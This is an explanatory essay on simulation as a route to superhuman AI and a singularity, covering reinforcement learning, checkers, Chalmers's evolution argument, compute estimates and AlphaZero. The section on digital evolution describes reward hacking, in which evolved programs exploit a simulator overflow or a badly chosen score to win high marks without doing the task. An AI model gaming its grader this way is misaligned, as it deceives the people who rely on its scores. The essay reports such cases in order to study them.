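# Simulation as a route to near-perfect AI and to the technological singularity

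## What simulation, near-perfect AI and the singularity mean

Several researchers have proposed that AI far beyond human ability could be developed by training it in simulated environments. A simulated environment is a program that stands in for the real world. An AI system acts, the program computes what happens next, and the system learns from the result. This training is cheap because a simulated robot can fall a million times without damaging a real one. It is also fast, and a game-playing program can play more games in a week than a person could in a lifetime.

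The proposed simulations contain different things, from evolving creatures to language models that do office work. Some proposals also include the possibility that AI systems from the simulations could help build better ones. Progress might then speed up until people could no longer predict or control it, which is roughly what writers mean by the technological singularity.

How plausible this is depends a good deal on how the terms are defined, and "near-perfect AI" in particular has no agreed technical meaning. Reinforcement learning provides the vocabulary needed to define it.

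### A corridor of five squares

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which actions that lead to reward become more likely. A small example is a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5. The agent (the learner, here a few lines of code) starts on square 1, and the goal is square 5. On each step it moves left or right, but if it moves left from square 1, it hits the wall and stays there. As in a small grid world in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent loses one point for an ordinary step and gains ten for the step that reaches the goal.

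The agent receives a *state*, which here is just the number of its square. It picks an *action*, left or right. The environment then returns a *reward* and a new state, and the loop goes round again until the agent reaches the goal. The rule by which the agent chooses its action in each state is its *policy*. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, defines the quantity that the agent tries to make large, the *return*, in the simplest case as the sum of the rewards up to the last step $T$:

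$$G = R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_T$$

The policy "always go right" reaches the goal in four steps, for a return of −1 −1 −1 +10 = 7, the highest possible. A policy that tosses a coin on every square takes 20 steps on average, for an average return of −9.

How does the agent get from the coin to the good policy without anyone telling it the answer? One standard method keeps a table with an entry for every pair of square and move, each entry being an estimate of the total reward from there on. At first the entries are all zero and the agent wanders. Sooner or later it steps from square 4 to square 5 and collects ten points, and the entry for "right, from square 4" goes up. The next time it steps from 3 to 4, the entry for that move goes up as well, because the move now leads to a square with a good entry. Knowledge of the goal creeps backwards along the corridor, one square at a time, until the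 entries satisfy

$$q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R + \max_{a'} q^*(s',a')\right]$$

A move is worth its own reward plus the value of the best next move. The textbook's version also discounts later rewards, which isn't necessary in a corridor with a definite end. For moves to the right from squares 1 to 4, the entries end up as 7, 8, 9 and 10. The agent then only has to pick the larger entry on each square. Most interesting problems have far too many states for a table, so a neural network replaces it, but the loop stays the same.

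### Four things called simulation

That loop is the same whether the corridor is a real hallway or a program, which is why simulation can be used for training. The problem is that the program may differ from the hallway. The size of that difference, the *simulator error*, varies a great deal between the things people call simulations.

A simulation of chess matches the real game exactly because the program applies the same rules, so a move that wins on the computer also wins on a wooden board. AlphaZero had this advantage when it learned chess by playing against itself.

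To simulate a robot, a programmer writes equations for masses, joints, friction and collisions, and a computer solves them in small time steps. The equations are approximations. A simulated floor may grip slightly too well, or a simulated motor may respond a few milliseconds too soon, and a policy trained in the simulation can come to depend on either error.

A *world model* is a simulator that a computer learns from data. Sutton and Barto's opening chapter, *Introduction*, describes a model of the environment as something that mimics the environment's behaviour. Given a state and an action, it might predict the next state and reward. Researchers now usually fit a neural network to recordings of past events, so they don't have to write down the physics. This is a large advantage for scenes whose physics nobody knows how to write down. But the network has little to learn from where recordings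 are sparse, and each predicted state becomes the input to the next prediction, so small errors can accumulate over a long run.

(Real training environments mix these kinds. In a simulated office, the spreadsheet may be ordinary software that behaves exactly as it would on an employee's screen, while the customer who sends the emails is another language model.)

Brain emulation is also called simulation, but it is a different proposal. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) treats emulation as close simulation, in which a computer reproduces a brain's internal processes in enough detail to replicate approximate patterns of its behaviour. This copies an existing mind, whereas the proposals here train or evolve a new one inside an environment. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to yield more intelligent systems, and he thinks learning and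 artificial evolution probably qualify. Emulation does not clearly qualify, because past a certain point copying a brain more faithfully does not make the copy more intelligent. He allows that emulated brains on fast hardware, or in large clusters, could speed up the search for another method, but that method would still have to supply the step beyond human intelligence.

### What "near-perfect" can mean

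The corridor suggests a definition. Write $J_E(\pi)$ for the average return of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $E$, and $J_E^*$ for the best average return that any policy could reach there. The gap between them is a form of what the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls regret, the difference in expected reward between the agent's policy and a reference policy:

$$\text{regret} = J_E^* - J_E(\pi)$$

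A policy is *near-perfect in E* when this gap is small, though how small is a matter of convention. An agent in the corridor that goes right 99% of the time and mistakenly goes left the other 1% averages about 6.93 out of a possible 7, which most people would call near-perfect.

The subscript $E$ matters because a policy that is perfect in one environment can fail in another. If the goal moves to square 1 and the agent starts on square 3, "always go right", which was perfect in the first corridor, becomes about as bad as a policy can be. The agent pushes against the far wall and loses a point on every step forever.

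The reward is part of the environment too, and it may not match what people wanted. Sutton and Barto give the example of a chess program rewarded for taking pieces. It might find a way to take pieces even if it loses the game, so by the definition above it could be near-perfect at its task while being a poor chess player. The definition also averages over the situations the agent meets. TD-Gammon, an early backgammon program that learned its game, played with exceptional skill, yet *Finite Markov Decision Processes* notes that it may have chosen badly in a large fraction of all possible positions, because those positions never came up against expert opponents. Such weaknesses are harmless while the opponents stay the same, but not when the agent meets new kinds of situations.

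Also, in practice, nobody knows $J_E^*$ for most environments. A finite problem always has a best policy, which can be found by solving a set of equations like the one for the corridor, one per state. But backgammon has about $10^{20}$ states, and according to the textbook, solving its equations would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of the day. So when somebody calls a system near-perfect, the evidence is nearly always a comparison with people or other programs, and "better than every human" is a much weaker claim than "close to the best possible".

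### Checkers, where somebody proved it

Checkers shows how far apart the two statements can be. The program Chinook lost narrowly to the world champion, Marion Tinsley, in 1992, and by 1996 it was much stronger than any human player. Eleven years later, in *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues (2007) announced a proof that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, and a strategy that never loses from the starting position with either colour.

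Some of their programs worked backwards from the end of the game. They listed every position with one piece on the board, then two, and so on up to ten, and marked each of the 39 trillion positions as a win, a loss or a draw. Other programs searched forwards from the opening moves until the lines of play reached positions in that database. The forward search took about $10^{14}$ steps, in a game with $5 \times 10^{20}$ positions. This small share is enough because a proof that one side can avoid losing needs only one good move for that side at each turn, against every possible reply.

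The proof leaves out many positions, so Schaeffer and colleagues call checkers only *weakly* solved. They know the outcome from the start of the game and a way to secure it, but not the best move in every position. If the opponent blunders, the stored proof may not contain the winning continuation. A player who follows it will never lose, but may fail to beat a weak opponent whom a stronger program would beat easily. The best way to play a two-player game depends on the opponent, and the proof establishes it only against one who makes no mistakes.

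Solving checkers also doesn't show that *learning* can reach perfection, because people wrote the search programs and the perfection came from checking cases exhaustively. That method doesn't scale very far. Chess has between $10^{40}$ and $10^{50}$ positions, roughly the square of the number in checkers, and Schaeffer and colleagues expected it to remain unsolved for a long time. If nobody can prove perfection in chess, where the rules are exact and fit on a page, nobody will prove it for running a company, so "near-perfect" can only be an estimate for tasks like that.

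### Recursive self-improvement, intelligence explosion, singularity

*Recursive self-improvement* is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research better. An *intelligence explosion* is one possible result, an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The *technological singularity* is the wider hypothesis that such an acceleration carries technology beyond human prediction or control. Writers often use these terms as if they were interchangeable.

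Recursive self-improvement does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. Chalmers gives the case of diminishing returns, in which a 10% gain in intelligence makes possible only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Each generation still improves on the last, but intelligence levels off at about 21% above where it started.

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine able to outdo any person at every intellectual activity would also outdo people at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), used "singularity" for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, a point past which "our models must be discarded". He wrote that he would be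 surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

Later writers have used "singularity" both more loosely and more strictly. Chalmers distinguishes a loose sense, in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences, from a strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. The strict sense comes from an arithmetic argument. If AI systems design their own processors, they might double their speed after two years, then, being twice as fast, after one more year, then after six months. If this pattern continues, infinitely many doublings fit within four years. Chalmers says this is presumably physically impossible, and he uses the word to mean Good's explosion without the infinities. The case for simulation doesn't need the infinities either.

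Simulation was already part of Vinge's reasoning. He wrote that animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection, which can test changes only in the real world. Humans can work through "what if" questions in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would open a regime as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. This analogy is not much of an argument, because it assumes that the fast simulations would be accurate enough to be useful.

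### The proposal as three claims

The simulation route to a singularity is easier to judge in pieces:

- **A.** Simulation can produce ability beyond the human level inside the simulation.
- **B.** That ability carries over to the world.
- **C.** It speeds up the making of better AI.

The main positions lean on these claims to different degrees.

| Position | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolving minds in a simulated world | Needed | Needed | Needed for a singularity |
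| Learning from simulated experience instead of human data | Needed | Needed | Needed for a singularity |
| Training in worlds that AI generates | Needed | Needed | Part of the method, since AI builds the training worlds |
| Training on simulated office and software work | Human level would do to begin with | Needed | Needed for a singularity |
| Scepticism about simulation | Can accept it | Rejects it for much of the world | Rejects it, or doubts that it leads to an explosion |

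A can hold while B and C fail. In checkers, A holds about as firmly as anything in AI: the program Chinook was better than every human, and its developers later proved that a computer need never lose. Chinook's skill carried over to real boards, where the rules are the same, but not to other tasks, such as playing chess or designing a better Chinook. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a bioinformatics company that used their research, but the company used the technique for searching very large data sets in parallel, and people had to recognize that it would be useful there.

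B can also hold without C. A robot that learns to walk in simulation and then walks well across a real car park has passed the test of transfer, but it has not advanced AI research. C does require some of B, because an AI system that speeds up AI research must be good at actual AI research, but it requires B only for the skills used in that work. Much of the work is programming and running experiments on computers, where a simulated task can be very close to the real one, so C could come true even if robots trained in simulation still could not walk reliably on real floors.

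## Evolving intelligence in a simulated world

In October 2009 David Chalmers gave a talk called "Simulation and the Singularity" at the Singularity Summit, a conference in New York. He proposed that people who want to create a mind better than their own should put computer programs into a virtual world and let the most intelligent ones reproduce over many generations, until some surpassed their makers. Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) compared the plan to the simulated world of the film *The Matrix*, but with only artificial inhabitants.

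The reasoning behind the plan is older. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, quote the roboticist Hans Moravec, who argued in 1976 that evolution had already shown intelligence to be achievable, and compared it to flight, which birds, bats and insects had managed long before people did. Chalmers had already come across Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) when he began thinking about an intelligence explosion as a graduate student.

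### From AI to AI+ to AI++

In the paper that followed the talk, Chalmers uses three labels. *AI* is at least as intelligent as an average human. *AI+* is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. *AI++* is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
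3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

So there will be AI++. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Every premise has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to continue.

The time limits are generous because Chalmers did not expect any of this soon. In 2010 he wrote that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. Richard Brown recalls in *The Singularity and Simulation* that when Chalmers gave the talk again in New York, he suggested it might come within 3,000 years.

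Evolution supports the first premise. It produced human-level intelligence without any foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to do the same much faster. (Chalmers also argues for the premise from brain emulation.)

The second premise depends on the method that produces the first AI. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at it doesn't make the children more intelligent. The argument needs a method that is extendible in Chalmers's sense, such as artificial evolution, where people could refine the algorithm or run it for longer. When the AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit, Chalmers replied that a small extension is enough, because the method only has to get from AI to AI+, after which the AI systems do the designing.

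The third premise rests on what Chalmers calls a *proportionality thesis*: an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose that each system can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, and that AI++ means 100 times human intelligence. The number of generations is then

$$n = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln 1.1} \approx 48.3$$

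so the 49th generation gets there. If the gains shrink from one generation to the next, as in Chalmers's case of diminishing returns, the sum comes out quite differently. He regards that as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his argument.

### Four methods, and a favourite that disappeared

In the talk, Chalmers compared four ways of getting to AI and beyond. David Wood (2009) recorded Chalmers's verdict on each the next day in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation*. The paper is more reserved than the talk.

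| Method | Verdict in the talk, from Wood's notes | Verdict in Chalmers's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Direct programming: people write the mind by hand | "Really hard" | Probably won't succeed, but would be extendible |
| Brain emulation: a computer copies a brain | "Not extendible" | Possible, but not clearly extendible |
| Learning: a simple system improves with experience | "Still hard" | Possible, and probably extendible |
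| Simulated evolution | "Where my money is" | Possible, and probably extendible |

The talk presented two advantages of evolution. The first is that it is the only method on the list that has already produced intelligence. The second, as The New Atlantis reported from the hall, is that the original intelligence need not be very smart, provided that it can give rise to something smarter. Chalmers added that a virtual world would be a safer place for this than a laboratory full of robots, an idea he called the "leakproof singularity".

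When David Chalmers (2010) announced the paper, he called it a written version of the talk, but it doesn't include the talk's preference for evolution. In the paper, he doubts that direct programming will succeed and doesn't rule out or rank the other three routes. He advises trying "human-based" AI first, meaning emulated or enhanced brains, because such minds would probably share human values. He still recommends developing other kinds of AI in virtual worlds, mainly for safety. In his later reply to critics, he gives the evolutionary argument only "a secondary role" behind emulation. Anyone who cites Chalmers's 2009 view that simulated evolution is the most likely route to superintelligence would have to explain why he stopped stating it.

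### Breeding a policy for the corridor

Artificial evolution needs a population, a source of variation, a test and a rule for selection. The five-square corridor, where the agent starts on square 1 and must reach square 5, is large enough to show how these parts work together.

Four letters can represent a policy, one for each square from 1 to 4, with R for right and L for left, so RRRR is the perfect policy. The evolutionary algorithm starts with a *population* of four random policies: LRLR, RLRL, RRLL and LLRR. It *tests* each one by running it in the corridor and recording the furthest square it reaches. RRLL gets to square 3 and then shuttles between 2 and 3. RLRL gets to square 2, and the two policies that begin with L never leave square 1. The algorithm *selects* the best two and deletes the rest. It then refills the population with copies of the survivors, changing one random letter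 in each copy to supply *variation*. As these steps repeat, a copy of RRLL eventually becomes RRRL and reaches square 4, and a copy of RRRL becomes RRRR.

No policy learned anything during its run. All the improvement came from deleting some policies and copying others.

The result depends heavily on the score. Suppose the test had used the corridor's original rewards, minus one for an ordinary step and plus ten for reaching the goal, with each run cut off after 20 steps. Every policy with an L gets stuck and scores −20, so selection cannot favor one over another until RRRR turns up by luck. With four letters, that takes 16 random tries on average. In a corridor of 100 squares, it takes $2^{99}$, or about $6 \times 10^{29}$. With the furthest-square score, each improvement in the long corridor needs one particular letter to change, which a random change hits one time in 99. At most 99 improvements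 are needed, so the search takes fewer than 10,000 tries on average.

Chalmers's proposal replaces the letters with something like the connection strengths of a neural network, the corridor with a virtual world, and the furthest-square score with a measure of intelligence. Whether it could work in a reasonable time depends on which of the two scores the intelligence measure would resemble.

### The price of repeating evolution

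Shulman and Bostrom separate two arguments that people often treat as one. The argument from *problem difficulty* is that intelligence can't be very hard to produce if blind evolution managed it, so engineers will find another way to do it. The argument from *evolutionary algorithms* is that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat evolution's search. Only the second argument describes a method whose computing requirements we can calculate.

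They start with insects, because most of the world's neurons outside the sea seem to belong to small animals. There are about $10^{19}$ insects. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, $10^5$, that makes $10^{24}$ neurons, and Shulman and Bostrom multiply by ten to cover all other animals. (All the humans alive before agriculture had fewer than $10^{18}$ between them.) The computer then has to get through a billion years of evolution in one year, so it must run a billion times faster than life. If simulating one neuron for one second takes $c$ operations, the required speed is

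$$10^{25} \times 10^{9} \times c \ \text{ operations per second}$$

The value of $c$ is very uncertain. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 operations, and an electrically realistic one needs 1.2 million. The most detailed models need up to 10,000 times more, while models that lump neurons together might need only one operation per neuron. So $c$ lies between 1 and $10^{10}$.

Shulman and Bostrom give the resulting range as $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$ operations per second. The upper figure follows from their inputs, but the lower one looks a thousand times too small, since $c = 1$ gives $10^{34}$. A lower figure of $10^{34}$ would also better fit their claim that a century of Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power, would not close the gap. At the pace they assume, a tenfold gain every 6.7 years, a century would take the fastest computer of 2012 from $10^{16}$ to about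 $10^{31}$, enough to reach their lower figure.

The computer must keep up these speeds for a year, or about $3 \times 10^7$ seconds, so the whole run takes between $3 \times 10^{41}$ and $3 \times 10^{51}$ operations.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* uses several quantities from biology to estimate how much computation advanced AI might need. She multiplies the activity of all the nervous systems alive at a typical moment, roughly $10^{25}$ operations per second, by roughly $10^{16}$ seconds of evolution to get an "evolution anchor" of about $10^{41}$ operations. This is close to the corrected lower end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, but both estimates depend on how much of a neuron's activity one counts, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks.

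The largest published estimate for training an AI model is about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. The gap is

$$\frac{10^{41}}{5 \times 10^{26}} = 2 \times 10^{14}$$

If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will cover the factor of $2 \times 10^{14}$ in about 20 years and reach the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range about 15 years after that. This is much sooner than a century of Moore's law would suggest, because spending on training has grown along with the speed of the chips. But spending can't grow like that for long. Without cheaper computation, a run $2 \times 10^{14}$ times larger would cost that many times as much.

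### What the estimates leave out

Both estimates cover only the animals' brains. They leave out bodies and environments, an omission Shulman and Bostrom state explicitly. Simulating the environment down to the level of particles would be hopeless. Robots in the real world would not need a simulated environment, but they would have to operate in real time, and repeating the important stages of evolution might then take millions of years.

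Shulman and Bostrom doubt that such realism is necessary. They think an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of the ancestral savannah, and that testing a creature could take far less computation than simulating its brain for a lifetime. This is plausible for a creature that has to prove theorems, but less clear for general intelligence, which may need a rich world to develop in. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen doubts that an AI without a body in such a world would be intelligent at all.

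As a compromise, Chalmers suggests giving the simulated world a simple physics and computing the minds separately, as ordinary virtual worlds already do. This takes little computation, but the inhabitants could take their own bodies apart and never find a brain, because the brain would be running outside their physics. They would have trouble improving their own minds unless the programmers gave them special access. They might instead build computers inside their world and develop AI on those, but every operation of the inner computer would have to run on the outer one, whose speed would limit any intelligence explosion inside the simulation.

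A programmer could reduce the computation required by avoiding much of the waste in natural selection and by arranging a smooth series of intelligence tests of increasing difficulty. Most natural selection acts on things other than intelligence, such as the endless contest between immune systems and parasites. It may even work against a larger brain, which uses energy and takes time to mature, especially where animals die young. Lethal mutations also keep recurring. Shulman and Bostrom say that the reduction could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude for all anyone knows, and this uncertainty dominates the calculation. The gap between Cotra's figure and the largest training run is about 14 orders of magnitude, so a reduction of 25 orders would make the experiment feasible already, while a reduction of 5 would leave it far out of reach. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the reduction probably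 isn't large enough.

### Was evolution lucky?

The calculation also assumes that one Earth is enough. Shulman and Bostrom contrast two hypotheses. In *Non-hard Intelligence*, small improvements lead all the way from the first nervous systems to human minds, and this happens on most planets with life. In *Hard Intelligence*, workable designs are so rare that only one planet with life in $10^{1000}$ ever produces human-level intelligence. On either hypothesis, anyone who asks how easily such intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did. Because of this *observation selection effect*, the evolution of humans seems to be no evidence that evolution could easily produce them again.

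How damaging it is depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the question with a fair coin toss. Ten people come into existence if the coin lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. One of them finds that she is in room 7. How should she think the coin landed?

Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption* (SSA), she should reason as if she were a random pick from everybody who exists in her reference class, here all the people in the rooms. Given heads, she was certain to be in one of the first ten rooms, and given tails the chance was only 1%. So

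$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.01} = \frac{100}{101}$$

Under the *Self-Indication Assumption* (SIA), her existence is also evidence that many people exist. Before she looks at the number on the door, she should think tails a hundred times as likely as heads. The low room number then cancels this advantage, and she ends at even odds.

The two rules give very different results when applied to evolution. Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, the observation that we evolved favours neither hypothesis, because all such beings find that they evolved. Under SIA, a universe full of intelligent species is $10^{1000}$ times as likely to contain observers like us, which favours Non-hard Intelligence so strongly that almost no other evidence could outweigh it. Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to SIA, but many people find its consequences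 hard to accept. For example, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to there being infinitely many observers like us has to become certain that they exist.

Without SIA, the evidence has to come from facts about life on Earth that intelligent observers would not necessarily find. One such fact is that intelligence also evolved outside the human line. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses still evolved large brains, memory and tool use. Crows and elephants, whose lines split from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago, are also impressively intelligent. If that level of intelligence were extremely unlikely to evolve, it would be surprising to find that it had evolved several times on one planet.

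Shulman's slides on the same question list three conclusions that the animal evidence allows: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, the step up from the level of a crow or chimpanzee is hard, or the common ancestor happened to have a brain design that was unusually easy to extend. An octopus may also be clever in a way that doesn't scale, much as a chess program can beat every human at chess but do nothing else useful. Nervous systems themselves also evolved only once.

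The timing of evolution is more informative, though it gives evidence both ways. Human intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear, and the Earth has perhaps another billion before the Sun makes it uninhabitable. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that this suggests intelligence is hard to evolve. The typical time it takes could have been almost anything, so it would be a coincidence if it were about the same as the life of a planet. If it were much shorter, we should expect to have appeared early. It is therefore probably much longer, and we were lucky to evolve in time.

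But the same facts limit how many times we can have been lucky. The economist Robin Hanson compares the history of life to picking a series of locks by trial and error with only an hour to do it. A lock that takes a million years on average will almost always defeat the picker. In the rare runs that succeed, though, it opens after perhaps a quarter of an hour, like the other hard locks, because otherwise the run would have failed. If there are $n$ hard steps, the chance of completing them all by time $t$ is proportional to $t^n$. Among the planets that succeed within their habitable period $T$, the share that has finished by time $t$ is therefore

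$$\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^n$$

We finished about four fifths of the way through. With seven hard steps, about a fifth of successful planets would finish as early as ours ($0.8^7 \approx 0.21$), which matches the 21% that Shulman and Bostrom quote from Hanson. With a hundred hard steps, the share drops to about $2 \times 10^{-10}$. This rules out a history with hundreds of wildly improbable steps, but not one with three or four.

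When the hard steps occurred matters more than how many there were. Engineers don't have to repeat the origin of life or of complex cells, so luck at those stages doesn't affect them, but luck in the design of the first nervous systems would be a serious obstacle. According to the model, more than one hard step is unlikely to have occurred in the six million years since our line split from the chimpanzees', but even one could be a serious problem. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects don't cripple the evolutionary argument, and that seems about right. But because of these effects, we can't infer that intelligence would evolve again just because it evolved once.

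### Selecting for survival and selecting for intelligence

After Chalmers gave the talk at the City University of New York, a philosopher in the audience objected that it blurred the differences between natural selection, artificial selection, physical evolution and virtual evolution. The objection is fair. In natural selection, intelligence spreads only where it helps animals survive and breed, whereas in artificial selection a breeder or programmer decides what counts as success. All the evidence that evolution can produce human minds comes from natural selection, but the hope of doing it in years instead of eons depends on artificial selection, which has never produced anything close to a human mind.

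The objection isn't decisive, because artificial selection might well be more efficient than natural selection. Dog breeders have changed dogs much faster than natural selection changed wolves. But breeders can see the traits they select for, such as short legs, while a programmer who wants general intelligence needs a score that rises when intelligence does, all the way from worm to human, and only then.

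That last condition has proved very difficult to meet. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune, Dusan Misevic and colleagues collected stories from researchers whose evolving programs had found unwanted solutions. In one experiment, simulated creatures were supposed to evolve fast ways of moving. Some populations evolved tall, rigid bodies that fell over, because falling from a height produces a lot of speed. In another, programs controlled the brakes that stop a landing aircraft. A few applied a force that would have broken a real aircraft apart, but the number was so large that it overflowed in the computer's memory and registered as zero, so the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing.

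Researchers now call this *reward hacking*, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the grader or simulator instead of doing the task. The falling creatures exploited a badly chosen score, which better scoring would fix. The braking programs are more worrying for Chalmers's plan because they exploited an error in the simulator, and selection favours programs that exploit such errors whenever doing so raises the score. A larger population and more generations make it more likely that some program will find one. The skill it evolved would then be useless outside the simulation.

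Could a programmer drop the score and let virtual creatures compete for survival, as real ones do? The ecologist Thomas Ray tried this around 1990 with Tierra, a world of small programs that copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. The results were striking at first. Parasites appeared that used other programs' copying instructions, and then hosts that resisted them. But after a while the novelty dried up, and artificial worlds since then have tended to level off in the same way. Nobody has a generally accepted explanation. It may be that the worlds are too small or too simple, in which case the cost of the surroundings, which the compute estimates leave out, is the part that matters most. (Open-endedness, the ability to keep producing things that are both new and learnable, has since become a research aim in its own right.)

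### Do engineers need evolution at all?

People don't have to build intelligence the way it evolved in nature. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the evolution of human minds shows that evolutionary search is one way to produce intelligence, not that it is the only or easiest way.

Directed learning usually takes far less computation than evolution. In the 100-square corridor, each test of a policy produced one number, and 98 out of 99 random changes did not improve the score. When training a neural network, the computer normally uses the network's errors to calculate whether a small increase or decrease in each connection strength would improve the result. It then adjusts millions or billions of connections at once, each in a useful direction, using only a few times the computation needed to run the network. A learner also keeps what it learns during its life, whereas in plain artificial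 evolution that knowledge disappears with the individual.

On this view, $10^{41}$ operations is an upper bound on the computation needed for human-level AI, and the true requirement may be many orders of magnitude lower. Cotra treated it roughly that way, giving the evolution anchor only 10% of the weight in her forecast. This is probably the right way to read the number, but the bound holds only if simulating the surroundings takes a negligible amount of computation and evolution did not depend on extraordinary luck in the stages that engineers would have to repeat. If evolution did depend on such luck, a faithful rerun of one planet's history would most likely use all $10^{41}$ operations and produce something like insects instead of human-level intelligence.

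## Learning from simulated experience instead of human data

David Silver and Richard Sutton want to build AI by directed learning instead of evolution, with agents that learn mostly from their own experience. Silver led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Sutton co-wrote the reinforcement learning textbook from which the corridor's equations come. In their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025), they argue that imitating people probably can't take AI past human ability in many important fields, but that learning from experience can.

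Human data here means what people have written, recorded or judged. Experience is the data an agent produces by acting in an environment and seeing what happens.

### The case for a ceiling

Silver and Sutton agree that imitation has worked well. A language model trained to predict human writing can compose a poem, solve a physics problem and summarise a contract. But they think developers have already used, or soon will use, most of the high-quality data that can improve a strong system. They also say that progress from imitation alone is "demonstrably slowing", though they give no measurement of this.

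The second difficulty is that human data doesn't include theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered yet, and a larger supply would not change that. An agent that had learned to reason from human texts 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one that had learned 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past these ways of thinking by making predictions and running experiments. Silver and Sutton think an agent has to do the same, or it will become an echo chamber for what people already believe.

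They find a similar limit in the way developers train language models after the imitation stage. A person picks the better of the model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to give similar answers. If the person fails to recognise a good idea, training steers the model away from it. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) say in *AlphaZero* that AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, in 2016, overturned hundreds of years of thinking about the game. A panel of Go teachers grading single moves might well have marked it as a mistake.

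The ceiling is softer than it sounds, however. Suppose three advisers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then right with probability

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

so a program that learned to imitate the majority would beat every adviser it learned from. It could also combine facts from two fields whose experts never talk to each other. This doesn't help with mistakes that everybody makes, such as the spirits, and those are the cases where the argument is convincing. Silver and Sutton themselves claim only that imitation "in isolation" is not enough.

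"Welcome to the Era of Experience" calls for data that improves as the agent does, because an improving agent will outgrow any fixed procedure for generating exercises. The proposed agent would learn continuously for months or years instead of in short conversations. It would act through computers and laboratory instruments, and its reward would come from measured results. It would plan with a world model and might stop reasoning in human language.

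Most of the essay's examples involve learning from the real world, such as a health assistant that learns from a user's heart rate and sleep. But a science agent could also run simulations, and its reward for finding a stronger material could come partly from a materials simulator. The main evidence that experience can take a program past human ability also comes from simulated worlds, above all board games.

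### How AlphaZero learned chess

AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone, without any human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a loop with four parts.

The first part is a neural network. It takes a position and returns a probability for each move, which estimates how likely a good player is to choose it, and a value $v$ between −1 and 1, which estimates the result. Its connection weights are random at the start, so both estimates are useless at first.

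Next comes the search, which improves on the network's first guess. For every move, AlphaZero runs 800 short simulations of how the game might continue. Each one follows the most promising line until it reaches a position that the search hasn't examined yet. The network evaluates this position, and the program adds the result to the averages of all the moves that led there. To decide which move to follow, the program compares scores that are roughly

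$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

Here $Q$ is the move's average value so far, $P$ is the network's probability for it, $n$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $N$ is the number of simulations so far. The constant $c$ is a little over 1.

Suppose the network assigns probabilities of 60% to a pawn move, 30% to a knight move and 10% to a queen move. After 100 simulations, the search has tried them 60, 30 and 10 times, with average values of 0.1, 0.3 and −0.2. With $c = 1.25$, their scores are 0.22, 0.42 and −0.09, so the next simulation follows the knight move even though the network gave the pawn move a higher probability. By the end, the 800 simulations might be split 200, 560 and 40, which changes the probabilities from 60%, 30% and 10% to 25%, 70% and 5%.

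The program then plays both sides of a game, picking moves in proportion to these shares. When the game ends, the rules determine the result $z$, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

The last part is retraining. For each position in the stored games, the program adjusts the network's connections to reduce

$$(z - v)^2 \;-\; \sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a$$

plus a small penalty on very large connection strengths. The first term compares the predicted result with the real one. If the network's value was 0.1 and the player went on to win, the term is 0.81. The second term compares the network's move probabilities $p$ with the search's shares $\pi$. In the example it starts at 1.09, and the lowest it can go is 0.75, when the network gives 25–70–5 without any search. The next search then starts from these better guesses and finds something better again.

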